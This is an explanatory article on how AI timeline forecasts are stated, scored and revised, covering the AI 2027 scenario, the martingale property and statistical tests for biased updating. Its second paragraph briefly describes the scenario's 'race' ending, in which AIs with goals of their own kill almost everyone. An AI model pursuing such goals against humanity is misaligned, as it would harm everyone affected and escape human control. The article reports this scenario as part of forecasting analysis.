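# AI timeline forecasts: base rates, calibration, and whether news moves them in only one direction

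## What an AI timeline forecast says and how it can be scored

An AI timeline forecast estimates when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability, such as writing all of a company's software or doing nearly every kind of desk work as well as the best human experts. Academic researchers, professional forecasters and the heads of AI companies publish these forecasts and revise them as news arrives. The dates have generally moved earlier. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), a RAND review that language models drafted and the human authors checked, describes a shift over five years from around mid-century towards the near term.

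Some forecasters have moved their timelines both earlier and later. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group founded by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean. In it, coding AIs become good enough during 2027 to speed up AI research itself, and within about a year AI is far better than the best humans at every cognitive task. The scenario then has two endings: a "race" ending, in which AIs with goals of their own kill almost everyone in 2030, and a "slowdown" ending, in which the leading company switches to a safer design and humanity survives.

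Over the rest of 2025 the authors moved their dates later. In April 2026 they moved them earlier, in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* by Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), subtitled "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!" In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) put the automation of AI research in 2027 after all. Either careful attention to evidence or overreaction to the latest events could produce these changes, and nobody can tell which from the dates alone. Even establishing what the dates were takes some care.

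### The most likely year and the median

A timeline forecast is a probability distribution over possible arrival dates, usually with some probability assigned to "never". Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is roughly AI that matches skilled humans at nearly all cognitive work. A forecaster who says "AGI in 2030" is giving only one date from the distribution. It may be the mode, which is the single most likely year, or the median, which is the date by which AGI has a 50 percent chance of arriving.

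The two differ when the distribution is lopsided. Timeline distributions usually are, because the forecast event can't happen earlier than today, but an unforeseen obstacle could delay it by decades. Here is an invented example.

| Arrival | Chance | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 or earlier | 10% | 10% |
| 2027 | 18% | 28% |
| 2028 | 14% | 42% |
| 2029 | 11% | 53% |
| 2030 | 9% | 62% |
| 2031–2035 | 20% | 82% |
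| Later or never | 18% | 100% |

The most likely year is 2027, since each year from 2031 to 2035 has only about a 4 percent chance. But the chance of arrival by the end of 2027 is 28 percent, and the cumulative probability does not pass 50 percent until the second half of 2029. The forecaster can therefore say without contradiction that 2027 is the most likely year and that arrival will probably come after 2028.

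Suppose the forecaster republishes the same table nine months later and this time quotes the median, 2029. A journalist who remembers the earlier figure of 2027 will write that the forecast has slipped by two years, although none of the probabilities have changed.

The year in *AI 2027* was the team's modal forecast at publication, and their medians were "somewhat longer", according to a note added to the scenario's page in November 2025. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander's post presenting the scenario, had already reported at launch that Kokotajlo's median moved from 2027 to 2028 during the writing, and that other team members had medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s. Alexander suggested thinking of the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", which puts roughly four-fifths of the probability on slower courses. The team kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's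 mode and because changing it would have been a nuisance. Lifland also gave the second reason in the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, where he said that moving the plot to 2028 or 2029 would have meant a lot of rewriting.

At the end of December 2025 the group released a new forecasting model, and in January several newspapers reported a long postponement. According to Antena 3's Romanian retelling, *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, the Guardian's article described 2027 as a "most likely" guess and quoted Kokotajlo's remark that his team's timelines had been longer than 2027 when they published. The article still compared 2027 with the early 2030s. In *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*, written for a Japanese trade site, 一色 compared 2027 with the new model's figure of May 2031 and reported a delay of about four years. eWeek's *How AI Progression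 May Be Buying Humanity Time* called 2027 a "central estimate", which many readers would take to mean the median. In April, Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) was still counting down the last year to a "prophesied AGI moment", though it also gave the forecasters' later dates.

AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* replied that some newspapers had implied the team was confident of 2027. It said several had compared the old mode with the date the new model gives when every input is set to its median, and had presented that date as Kokotajlo's view, though the model's website showed Lifland's inputs by default. The team conceded that it had not displayed its old medians or its new mode very prominently, and it changed the website. In comments on the forum copy, the team added that it had written to each publication. One replied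 and denied that its article contained any mistake.

The date "with median parameters" can differ a good deal from the median date. Suppose a project has two independent stages, each equally likely to last one, two or five years. The median length of each stage is two years, so a model with both inputs at their medians gives four years. But only four of the nine equally likely combinations finish within four years, and the median for the whole project is six. A forecaster may also distrust the model and adjust its output. The AI Futures Project publishes such adjusted figures as "all-things-considered" forecasts. In January 2026, Lifland's forecast was about a year and a half later than his model's output for one milestone and about a year and a half earlier for another.

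The newspapers were right that the forecasts had moved later, although their comparisons were bad. Between April 2025 and January 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for AGI became about two and a half years later, and Lifland's about three and a half. The delay the newspapers reported for Lifland was nearly the right size, more or less by accident.

### What the dates are dates of

Forecasts also differ in which milestone they predict. The AI Futures Project defines its nearer milestones by what an AI company would choose. Automated Coder (AC) is the point at which a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) is the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers working without AI. Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) is at least as good as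 top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Kokotajlo and Lifland mean TED-AI when they give a date for AGI.

Surveys of AI researchers use other targets. Many ask about "high-level machine intelligence" but define it differently. Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked about machines that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical human, while Katja Grace and colleagues asked about machines that outperform humans at every task. Grace's team also asked about the full automation of labor. Sarma and colleagues report that the medians in her 2023 survey were 2047 for high-level machine intelligence and 2116 for full automation. They also warn against confusing when a capability first exists with when it affects the economy. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs before 2045 could both be right.

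Forecasters estimate when AI will reach one of these milestones by extrapolating something measurable. The best-known quantity is the time horizon, which the evaluation organization METR measures. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human would need, that it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 or 80 percent. Suppose the best model's horizon is one hour, full coding automation needs a horizon of one working year (about 2,000 hours), and the horizon doubles every four months. Reaching 2,000 hours takes about eleven doublings, or 44 months. If the horizon doubles every five and a half months, it takes about five years. In early 2026, Kokotajlo revised his estimate of the doubling time from five and a half months to four, so a plausible change in a single input can move a forecast date by more than a year.

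The required horizon is even less certain. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledged that nobody knows which horizon corresponds to AC, or whether any finite one does. They had come to prefer coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up the work of software engineers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means no speed-up, so they estimate how fast the excess over 1 is doubling and extend that trend. Coding uplift differs from the speed-up of AI progress as a whole, because research also needs computing power for experiments, which faster coding does not supply. The scenario in *AI 2027* uses a broader measure than coding uplift. In it, by early 2026, AI makes the software side of AI progress 1.5 times as fast as it would be with humans alone.

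### Scoring a forecast

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and frequencies. Of the events to which a well-calibrated forecaster gives 30 percent, about 30 percent happen. It takes many events to check this, and a forecaster can be calibrated while being fairly useless, for example by quoting the long-run average every time. The Brier score, which takes its name from the meteorologist Glenn Brier, rewards both calibration and the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones:

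Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here N is the number of forecasts, pᵢ is the probability the forecaster gave event i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if not. A perfect score is 0, the worst possible is 1, and a forecaster who always says 50 percent gets 0.25.

The invented table above gives probabilities for three yes-or-no questions: 28 percent for arrival by the end of 2027, 42 percent by the end of 2028 and 53 percent by the end of 2029. If the milestone arrives during 2029, the score is (0.28² + 0.42² + 0.47²)/3, or about 0.16. A sceptic who had said 5, 8 and 12 percent would get 0.26. If it arrives after 2029, the first forecaster gets 0.18 and the sceptic 0.01. The timing of a single event settles all three questions and determines which forecaster scores better, so the scores are almost no evidence of which one is better calibrated.

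AGI is an event of this sort, and by the definitions above it has not happened. Sarma and colleagues conclude that there are no resolved forecasts of AGI by which to judge forecasters. They add that a good record on short-term, well-specified questions may not carry over to a distant, vaguely defined one. There is also no empirical basis for choosing between AI researchers, who know the field, and "superforecasters", who have outstanding prediction records in other areas.

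Anyone who gave 90 percent to AGI by 2025 has already done badly, but nobody can show that a forecast of 2080 was too late until AGI arrives. Any count today of failed AGI predictions can therefore include only those that were too early. Some forecasts are also conditional. Lifland and colleagues made their November 2026 dates conditional on no substantial deliberate slowdown, so those dates will go unscored if companies or governments impose one.

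Three kinds of evidence have to substitute for the missing record. One is past predictions about AI, many of whose dates have passed. They can supply a base rate, which is how often something came true in comparable past cases, but most of them were informal and vague about what they predicted.

Forecasts can also be scored on the growing number of short-range questions that have resolved. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. The scenario in *AI 2027* predicted faster progress than occurred. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, put progress on its quantitative measures at about 65 percent of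 the predicted pace, and later at about 75 percent. Both results concern forecasts only a year or two ahead and don't address the harder question of how much progress AGI requires.

Forecasts of AGI can be checked years before it arrives by looking at the pattern of revisions, which are the changes between successive forecasts of the same event by the same source. If a forecaster can tell today that next year's probability will on average be higher, today's probability is too low. Revisions can be used this way only if the milestone and the statistic stay the same from one forecast to the next. The newspaper comparisons of January 2026 did not meet this condition.

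## When a run of revisions in one direction is reasonable

A forecaster's probability today should equal the average of the probabilities they expect to hold later. Mathematicians call this the martingale property. An unbiased forecaster can still revise in the same direction for years, because the rule doesn't require them to move up about as often as they move down, though many people misread it that way.

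### Why revisions average zero

Let H be the hypothesis that AGI arrives by the end of 2030, and let E be a result that may or may not come in during the next year, such as a new model completing a month-long software project. Either E happens or it doesn't, so the law of total probability splits the chance of H in two:

P(H) = P(H and E) + P(H and not E)

P(H) = P(H | E) × P(E) + P(H | not E) × P(not E)

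P(H | E) means the probability of H given E. A consistent forecaster's forecast in a year will be P(H | E) if E happens and P(H | not E) if it doesn't. The right-hand side is therefore the average of next year's two possible forecasts, each weighted by its probability today. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) derived the rule this way in *Conservation of Expected Evidence*. The rule extends to any number of possible results and successive revisions.

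If E would raise the forecast, subtracting P(H) from both sides gives a more useful form:

chance of a rise × size of the rise = chance of a fall × size of the fall

A 90 percent chance of revising up by one point has to be balanced by a 10 percent chance of revising down by nine, so that the expected change is zero. In *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023), Joe Carlsmith gives the example of someone who is 99 percent sure that Trump has won an election and is about to open the newspaper. They can be 99 percent sure that they will revise up to 100 percent, but they can't adopt 100 percent in advance, because there is a 1 percent chance that they will drop to zero.

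People who know the rule well still get this wrong. In *Mistakes with Conservation of Expected Evidence* (2019), Abram Demski admits he used a wrong version of it for some time. In *Rational predictions often update predictably* (2023), Gregory Lewis disputes the common belief that a rational forecast should follow a symmetric random walk, equally likely to rise or fall at each step. He points out that the martingale property requires only that the mean of the possible later forecasts equal the current forecast. If those later forecasts are skewed, most revisions can go one way while the average revision is still zero.

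Forecasts that obey the martingale property can follow a symmetric random walk or a skewed path, and the two look very different. In *You should update by +-1% on AI doom surprisingly frequently*, Thomas Kwa calculated that a probability that starts at 50 percent and moves one point at a time needs about 2,500 steps on average to reach 0 or 100, which is four or five steps a week over ten years. One reply to Kwa described someone who also starts at 50 percent but thinks the danger is spread evenly over the ten years and would come without warning. This person's forecast moves by about a tenth of a point in a typical week and makes at most one large jump.

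### Two unbiased forecasters who mostly move one way

Lewis's main case is an event that could happen at any time, such as the death of a head of state, when the question is whether it will happen before a deadline. Suppose a forecaster thinks AGI has a 50 percent chance of arriving within five years, and the same chance of arriving in each year if it hasn't arrived already. The yearly chance of non-arrival, raised to the fifth power, must equal 0.5, so it is 87.1 percent and the yearly chance of arrival is 12.9 percent.

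After one year without AGI, four years remain before the deadline. The chance of arrival in those four years is 1 − 0.871⁴, or about 42.6 percent, so the forecaster comes down by 7.4 points. The alternative was a 12.9 percent chance of AGI arriving during the year, which would have sent the forecast to 100. The two outcomes average out:

0.129 × 100% + 0.871 × 42.6% = 50%

| Years passed without AGI | Chance of AGI by the original deadline | Median arrival, in years from the start |
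|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5 |
| 1 | 42.6% | 6 |
| 2 | 34.0% | 7 |
| 3 | 24.2% | 8 |
| 4 | 12.9% | 9 |
| 5 | 0% | 10 |

The forecaster has a 50 percent chance of going all the way down the middle column, revising downward five years in a row by larger and larger amounts. Each of those forecasts is reasonable. A forecaster who went straight to zero would be overconfident, because AGI arrives in the other half of cases.

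Tom Davidson forecast AGI using yearly chances of this kind. Epoch AI's *grokking semi informative priors* explains that he multiplied the chances of no AGI in each year from 2022 to 2036, given that none had arrived before, and subtracted the product from 1. His central estimate was 8 percent. If the yearly chance of AGI were constant, it would be a little over half a percent, and a year without AGI would lower the estimate from 8 percent to about 7.5.

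A run of upward revisions can be just as reasonable. Suppose a forecaster gives a 40 percent chance of AGI by some date, and the main threat to that forecast is a 20 percent chance that the next quarter brings signs of a plateau, which would cut it to 10 percent. If no such signs appear, the forecast has to rise to 47.5 percent, because 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 47.5 = 40. The forecaster therefore has an 80 percent chance of revising upward that quarter.

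Now suppose the same 20 percent risk returns every quarter until the bad news comes, when the forecast drops to 10 percent and stays there. With no bad news, the forecast rises from 40 percent to 47.5, 57, 69 and then 83 percent over four quarters. An unbiased forecaster therefore has a 41 percent chance (0.8⁴) of more than doubling their probability in a year without once revising it downward. A critic who saw only those five numbers would probably accuse them of updating too slowly.

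### Moving towards the truth

A forecaster can often say which direction the next revision will probably take. In Lewis's example, the forecasting platform Metaculus gave Emmanuel Macron a 60 percent chance in January of winning the 2022 French presidential election. Someone who shares that estimate should expect the next piece of news to favour Macron, since he will probably win and news tends to favour the eventual winner. Good news might raise the forecast to 63 percent and bad news lower it to 54. If good news is twice as likely as bad, the expected forecast is still 60 percent. The forecast already reflects that good news is likely but not certain, so it should still rise when good news arrives.

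Carlsmith has a similar rule of thumb, that people should generally expect new evidence to move them towards what they now think is true. Someone who considers an AI catastrophe unlikely should therefore expect to become less worried over time, and should be suspicious if the opposite keeps happening. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of Carlsmith's essay objected that the rule fails for events that could come at any time. If the event happens at the end of the period, the forecaster has moved away from the truth at every step before that.

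The objection is right about the number of revisions, but the rule holds for their average. Bayesian Spectacles' *Geometric Intuition for a Surprising Result* illustrates this with two rival statistical models that each start at 50 percent. The first model's expected probability after the data come in is 60 percent if it is true and 40 percent if it is false. The constant-chance forecast follows the same pattern. When AGI arrives within the five years, the forecast after one year averages 57.4 percent, up from 50, even though it has fallen in about three-quarters of those cases. When AGI does not arrive in that time, the forecast after one year averages 42.6 percent.

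A record of past revisions can look biased when it isn't. Suppose a forecaster starts out unsure whether AI abilities double every four months or every eight, and learns which from noisy data. If the answer is four, the forecast dates will tend to move earlier year after year, and if it is eight, they will tend to move later. The forecaster can't know in advance which it will be, so the expected revision, averaged over both possibilities, is zero. But only one of them is true, so anyone who looks back will see a trend.

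Another comment on Carlsmith's essay describes the same problem in financial markets. It cites work by Farmer, Nakamura and Steinsson on charts in which market forecasts of interest rates seem to change predictably, and attributes the pattern to rational learning about something that changes slowly. If AI progress has been faster than a reasonable person would have guessed in 2015, then reasonable people's timelines should have shortened repeatedly since. Those people were all watching the same events, so their agreement adds little evidence.

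### Medians drift later while nothing arrives

The martingale property applies to the probability of a fixed event, such as AGI by the end of 2030, but not to a median date. In the constant-chance example, the median starts five years away. After a year without AGI, the forecaster is in the same position as before, so the median is again five years away and its date has moved a year later. The third column of the table shows this shift every year.

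The small chance of early arrival doesn't make up for the drift. If AGI arrives in the first year, it does so after about half a year on average. The expected median after one year is therefore 0.129 × 0.5 + 0.871 × 6, or about 5.3 years from the start, compared with 5 today. The mean arrival date in this example is a martingale. It starts at 7.2 years, rises to 8.2 if AGI doesn't arrive in the first year, and averages 7.2 over both outcomes. But a forecast with any probability of "never" has no finite mean, so forecasters have good reason to publish medians instead.

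AGI has not arrived, so every forecast revision in the published record comes from the period before it. The sudden jump to certainty that would balance the slow drift can't appear in the record until AGI arrives.

How fast should an unbiased median drift? Write F(t) for the probability that the original forecast gave to arrival by time t. If time t comes without AGI, a share 1 − F(t) of the original probability is left, and half of that must lie beyond the new median m. So

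1 − F(m) = (1 − F(t)) / 2, which gives F(m) = ½ + F(t)/2

Each year that passes without AGI moves a forecaster's median date later. When the shift is small, its size in years is roughly half the probability that has expired divided by the yearly probability around the median. If a forecaster gave 2 percent to the year just gone and gives about 10 percent to each year around the median, half the expired probability is one percentage point, so the median moves by a tenth of a year, or about five weeks. A forecaster who thought AGI was practically impossible for the next few years learns almost nothing when it doesn't appear in that time.

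When a forecast puts more probability on the early years, its median can move later by more than a year per year. The invented forecast in the previous section put 42 percent on arrival by the end of 2028, and its median fell in about September 2029. Suppose the forecaster learns nothing except that AGI hasn't come, and that the probability in each row of the table is spread evenly over that row's years. The median moves to about March 2030 at the end of 2026, to the middle of 2031 a year later, and to the spring of 2033 a year after that. The last two shifts are each longer than a year because the more probable early years have passed and the remaining probability is spread thinly over later ones.

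It is therefore a mistake to expect published medians to stay fixed. If a forecaster gave AGI a substantial chance of arriving soon and the median hasn't moved for several years, other evidence must have moved it earlier by enough to cancel the drift from time passing without AGI. A move to a later median may be reasonable, depending on its size. Kokotajlo's median for AGI moved about two and a half years later in the nine months to January 2026. With a constant yearly chance of AGI, nine months without it would move the median nine months later, so other evidence or a changed model probably accounts for most of the rest.

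### How far a probability can be expected to climb

Skewed revisions are reasonable, but Carlsmith gives a limit on how much one-way movement a forecaster can think likely. The chance that your probability for something will ever rise to x times its present value is at most 1/x, so nobody should think it more than 50 percent likely that their probability will ever double, or more than 10 percent likely that it will ever go up tenfold.

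To prove the bound, let c be the current probability and q the chance that it ever reaches x times c. Suppose we record the forecast when it first reaches that level or, if it never does, when the question resolves. The average of the recorded number is still c, because a rule for when to stop watching can't change the average of a martingale of this kind. The recorded number is at least xc with probability q, and otherwise at least zero. So c is at least q × x × c, which means q is at most 1/x.

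The limit also applies to downward revisions, using the probability that the event won't happen. Someone who gives a 90 percent chance of AGI by 2035 gives a 10 percent chance that it won't arrive by then, and should expect at most a one in three chance that their forecast will ever fall to 70 percent.

It also limits swings back and forth. A commenter on the LessWrong copy worked out the odds for a person whose probability swings between 20 and 30 percent. Each rise from 20 to 30 has at most a two in three chance, and each fall back has at most a seven in eight chance, so the chance of ten complete swings is under half a percent. Forecasters sometimes cite their moves in both directions as proof that they follow the evidence. One or two reversals fit that claim well enough, but a long series would suggest overreaction.

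Carlsmith's own subject is the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI. He wrote soon after the release of GPT-4, when many people were becoming more worried because the new model impressed them. That makes sense for people who were surprised by the model. But many, including Carlsmith, had already expected models to get much better. He thinks their gut feelings had lagged behind their explicit beliefs, so seeing their prediction come true felt like news.

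His example uses GPT-6, then hypothetical. Someone is 80 percent sure that it will be "scary smart". If it is, they will put the chance of catastrophe at 50 percent, and if it isn't, at 10 percent. Their probability today should be 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 10, or 42 percent. But they may fail to imagine in advance how they will feel, and say 20 percent for the first case, which brings the total down to 18. They would then agree to sell a ticket that pays $100 in a catastrophe for $30, on condition that GPT-6 turns out scary smart. If it does, they must hand over for $30 a ticket they now value at $50.

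Carlsmith found the same mistake in his own work. In 2021 he estimated a 5 percent chance of catastrophe by 2070 and a 65 percent chance that the relevant kind of advanced AI would exist by then. Together these estimates implied that, once such systems existed, he would be about 92 percent confident of survival. He realized he expected to be much more frightened than that, and soon more than doubled his estimate of the chance of catastrophe.

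Forecasters can make this mistake with AI timelines too. Suppose a forecaster expects abilities to keep doubling every four months, but brings their dates forward whenever a new model lands on that trend. Each such model is some evidence, since the trend might have broken, but the derivation above limits how far it can raise the forecast. P(H) is at least P(H | E) × P(E), so P(H | E) can't exceed P(H) / P(E). If the forecaster was 90 percent sure that the next model would be on trend and gave AGI by 2030 a 30 percent chance, an on-trend model can't justify raising that chance above 33 percent. If they raised it to 45 percent, at least one of the three probabilities would be wrong.

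Some small, predictable increases pass this test. Carlsmith credits Katja Grace with the example of a boat on a river that has an 80 percent chance of a waterfall two miles down. If the river is safe, there will be a sign a mile before that point. A waterfall has a 10 percent chance of being big enough to kill the passengers, so their risk of death is now 8 percent. They will probably see no sign, and the risk will then rise to 10 percent. The passengers can therefore expect to become more worried about something they think probably won't happen. Someone who expects AGI but thinks it will probably be safe may be in this position, as long as they can't get earlier evidence about how safe it will be. Even so, the absence of a sign raises the passengers' risk only from 8 percent to 10, nowhere near 50.

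### The advice to "update all the way"

People who notice a steady trend in someone's beliefs sometimes tell them to skip the intermediate steps. Carlsmith mentions Connor Leahy's tweeted advice to "just update all the way, bro". Lewis quotes a Facebook post in which Yudkowsky complained of watching others move slowly and predictably toward views he had jumped to six years before.

The advice is sound when the forecaster can foresee the average change. *Understanding Eliezer's "Any Fact Would Move Me in the Same Direction"* (2022) shows that if almost anything you might learn would raise your probability, your present probability is too low. A commenter there gave the planning fallacy as an example. Any particular setback would delay a project, but people who expect some setback still plan as if there will be none. Suppose ten separate obstacles could each delay AGI by a year, and each has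 a 10 percent chance of occurring. A forecaster who ignores all ten because each is unlikely has a mean date one year too early and should move it now.

A trend in past revisions is a much weaker reason to jump ahead to where the trend points. Consider the forecaster at 40 percent who, if all goes well, will be at 83 percent in a year. Moving to 83 percent now would ignore the 59 percent chance that the plateau appears and the trend reverses. An honest forecast of 40 percent has an expected Brier score of 0.24, while stating 83 percent raises it to 0.43, which is worse than always saying 50 percent.

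The trend may also have already gone too far. Suppose a forecaster starts at 20 percent, hears that a respected colleague has become convinced that AGI is near, and multiplies the odds by 1.5, which raises the forecast to 27 percent. Four more colleagues then become convinced, and the same adjustment for each raises the forecast to 36, 46, 56 and 65 percent. If all five were reacting to the same report, the forecaster has counted it five times. The forecast should then go back to somewhere near 27 percent, even though its steady rise looks like slow progress towards certainty.

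Being ahead of the crowd is also a weak defence. Lewis imagines ten events to which a well-calibrated crowd gives 90 percent each, and one person who gives 99 percent to all of them. Nine happen, and in those cases the crowd moves towards the person's view as the evidence comes in, so the person seems to have seen it first. Yet their Brier score is 0.098, worse than the crowd's 0.090, because their larger error on the one failure outweighs their smaller errors on the nine successes. Yudkowsky may have been right to move early about AI, but the crowd's later movement in his direction isn't enough to show that he was.

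Carlsmith also warns against the opposite mistake of keeping a forecast low because a large revision would make the earlier one look bad. If the old number was careless, he says, the forecaster should say "oops" and move to the best current estimate. His rule restricts what people can expect of their future beliefs, and it is not a reason to keep an old number.

### Predicting one's own next revision

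It is still suspicious if a forecaster can predict the average direction of their own next revision. They can check by writing down the forecasts they might hold in a year, with the chance of each, and comparing the average with their current forecast. Someone at 40 percent who sees equal chances of being at 30, 45 and 60 percent has an average of 45, so their current forecast is too low. If they instead expect an 80 percent chance of being at 47.5 percent and a 20 percent chance of being at 10 percent, the average is 40 and the forecast needs no correction, even though they are more confident that the next revision will be upward.

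Under-reaction fails this check. Suppose new evidence justifies going from 40 to 60 percent, but the forecaster moves only to 50, then drifts up to 60 over the next year without learning anything new. If they had candidly predicted their own future forecast when they were at 50, their prediction would have averaged 60. Lewis accepts that under-reaction can produce a one-way run, but he thinks it takes a record over many questions to distinguish it from sound forecasting. A run in a single forecaster's AGI dates is modest evidence of under-reaction at most. If forecasters who under-react produce such runs twice as often as good ones, seeing a run raises the odds that a forecaster is under-reacting only from even to two to one.

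An exception applies to people who have good reason to distrust their future judgment. Carlsmith mentions the nervous flyer, who knows that a crash will seem far more likely on the plane than it does at home, and who shouldn't adopt that estimate in advance. A forecaster might likewise expect the excitement around each new model to make them revise too far. They can keep today's number, but they should also plan to discount that excitement when it comes.

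Forecasters seldom publish what they expect to believe later. In the post that Lewis quotes, Yudkowsky wondered whether Metaculus would do better if it forecast what its forecast would be in three years. If the average answer differed from the current forecast, at least one of the two would be wrong, and people could see this before AGI arrived.

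## How to test whether revisions are symmetric

Forecasters update symmetrically if they respond as strongly to bad news as to equally informative good news. A test for bias in a forecaster's revisions usually has to rely on the published forecasts alone. An unbiased forecaster can revise mostly in one direction, so counting upward and downward revisions isn't enough. Economists have several tests for a record of revisions, but these require far more data than a single AI forecaster is likely to have published.

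### Comparing movement with uncertainty

News that makes a forecaster change their mind should, on average, also leave them more certain. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, built a test on this principle. For a series of probabilities p₀, p₁, …, p_T that one forecaster gives to the same event, they compare two quantities:

movement = Σ (pₜ₊₁ − pₜ)²

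uncertainty reduction = p₀(1 − p₀) − p_T(1 − p_T)

The uncertainty p(1 − p) is highest at 50 percent, where it is 0.25, and falls to zero at 0 and 100 percent. An unbiased forecaster's movement and uncertainty reduction have the same expected value. To see why, take a single revision from p to q and subtract the reduction from the movement. The q² terms cancel and leave

movement − reduction = (2p − 1)(p − q)

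The forecaster already knows p, and by the martingale property the expected value of q is p. The expected difference is therefore zero for each revision and for the sum of any number of revisions.

Augenblick and Rabin illustrate this with someone who watches two coin tosses and forecasts whether both will be heads. The forecast starts at 25 percent. If the first toss is tails, it drops to zero and stays there, for a movement (the sum of squared changes) of 1/16. If the first toss is heads, it rises to 50 percent and then goes to 0 or 100 percent, for a movement of 5/16. The two cases are equally likely, so the average movement is 3/16, which equals the starting uncertainty of 0.25 × 0.75.

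Here are four invented series of forecasts for a question such as whether AGI will arrive by the end of 2030. The last two belong to the forecaster in the previous section who has a 20 percent chance each quarter of seeing signs of a plateau.

| Forecasts (%) | Movement | Uncertainty reduction |
|---|---|---|
| 50, 55, 60, 65, 70 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| 30, 35, 40, 45, 50 | 0.01 | −0.04 |
| 40, 47.5, 57, 69, 83 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
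| 40, 47.5, 57, 69, 10 | 0.37 | 0.15 |

The first series has only a quarter as much movement as uncertainty reduction. A single jump from 50 to 70 percent would have a movement of 0.04, equal to the reduction, but covering the same distance in four steps cuts the movement to 0.01. A forecaster who under-reacts would tend to produce this pattern, since they become more confident through small revisions.

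But one such series doesn't prove bias, because movement and reduction are equal only on average across everything that could have happened. The third series also has too little movement, even though its forecaster is unbiased and has a 41 percent chance of producing it. If the plateau appears in the fourth quarter instead, the series has more than twice as much movement as reduction.

The second series shows a more awkward limitation. It has the same four upward steps as the first but runs towards 50 percent, so uncertainty rises and the movement looks excessive. The test detects whether forecasts tend to drift towards 50 percent or away from it. Suppose a forecaster under-reacts to good news about AI for years, and their probability of AGI by 2030 rises slowly from 10 percent to 50 percent. The test would point to over-reaction until the question resolves or the forecast goes well past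 50 percent.

A single series can still show that a forecaster moves too much. If an unbiased forecaster starts at 50 percent, the total movement (the sum of squared changes in the forecast) averages 0.25 by the time the question resolves, so it can exceed 5 at most 5 percent of the time. Augenblick and Rabin tighten that cutoff to about 2.07 and suspect that the true one is near 1.31. Thirteen swings between 30 and 70 percent would exceed 2.07. They also prove that no such cutoff exists for too little movement. In their example, a politician wins an election unless he makes a gaffe, which is very unlikely on any given day. If he wins, the forecast has risen slightly each day, and the total movement is close to zero.

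### What the movement test needs, and what it found

To test for under-reaction, one has to combine many revisions. Augenblick and Rabin take the difference between movement and reduction for each of n revisions and compute

Z = √n × (average difference) / (standard deviation of the differences)

If the forecasters are unbiased and the sample is large enough, Z lies between −1.96 and 1.96 about 95 percent of the time. Thousands of tiny revisions contain little information, so the number of revisions is a poor guide to whether the sample is large enough. Based on simulations, Augenblick and Rabin recommend a total movement of at least 3. A forecaster who revises by five points at a time would need 1,200 revisions to reach that. Twelve questions that start at 50 percent and then resolve would also reach 3 on average. Neither is feasible for someone who has a single AGI forecast and updates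 it a few times a year.

They applied the test to a forecasting tournament in which 3,408 volunteers made 593,218 forecasts about 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. Movement exceeded uncertainty reduction by 20 percent, so the forecasters overall changed their minds too much. About 64 percent of individual forecasters showed excess movement, and those who moved too much in the first half of a year tended to do so again in the second. Random reporting errors would have to be implausibly large to explain the result, with a standard deviation of 13 percentage points when the true belief was 50 percent. The tournament paid people for taking part, not for accuracy, which may have made some of them careless.

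The excess was smaller in betting markets. It was 4.6 percent across more than seven million price observations from sports matches on the exchange Betfair, and it fell to 1.2 percent when Augenblick and Rabin dropped the smallest trades.

A forecaster can pass the test and still be inaccurate, either because they ignore half the news or because they respond to it sensibly but are wrong about how AI progress works. Someone who forgets all earlier evidence and forecasts correctly from the latest signal alone is well calibrated, but fails the test because their forecasts keep moving without ever becoming more certain.

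The test also requires probabilities, but AI forecasters often publish dates instead. Augenblick and Rabin prove that no series of expected values, however erratic, is suspicious unless one also knows how uncertain the forecaster was. For example, suppose a forecaster's mean date for AGI has a 99 percent chance of moving one year earlier at each update and a 1 percent chance of moving 99 years later. The expected change is zero, but the date will probably keep moving earlier for a long time. Median dates are even less useful for the test, since they can drift even when the forecaster is unbiased. The test does work if a forecaster publishes a full distribution over years, because movement and uncertainty can be added up across the years.

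When forecasters predict a quantity on a set date, their stated uncertainty should shrink as the date approaches. Clements, Rich and Tracy (2024), in *An Investigation into the Uncertainty Revision Process of Professional Forecasters*, found strong evidence that forecasters' stated variances behave as Bayesian learning predicts. AGI has no set date, so the same check would be misleading. If the chance of AGI is the same every year, the spread of possible arrival dates stays equally wide until AGI arrives.

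### Predicting a revision from the one before

An older test comes from the economist William Nordhaus. If a forecast already contains all the information available when the forecaster made it, then knowing how they revised it last time should be no help in predicting how they will revise it next. Nordhaus (1987), in *Forecasting Efficiency*, called this weak efficiency. Write rₜ for the revision at time t, which is the new forecast minus the previous forecast of the same event. The simplest version of the test estimates

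rₜ = a + b × rₜ₋₁ + error

An efficient forecaster has a = 0 and b = 0. A nonzero a means that revisions drift steadily in one direction. A positive b means that revisions tend to continue in the same direction, and a negative b means that they tend to reverse.

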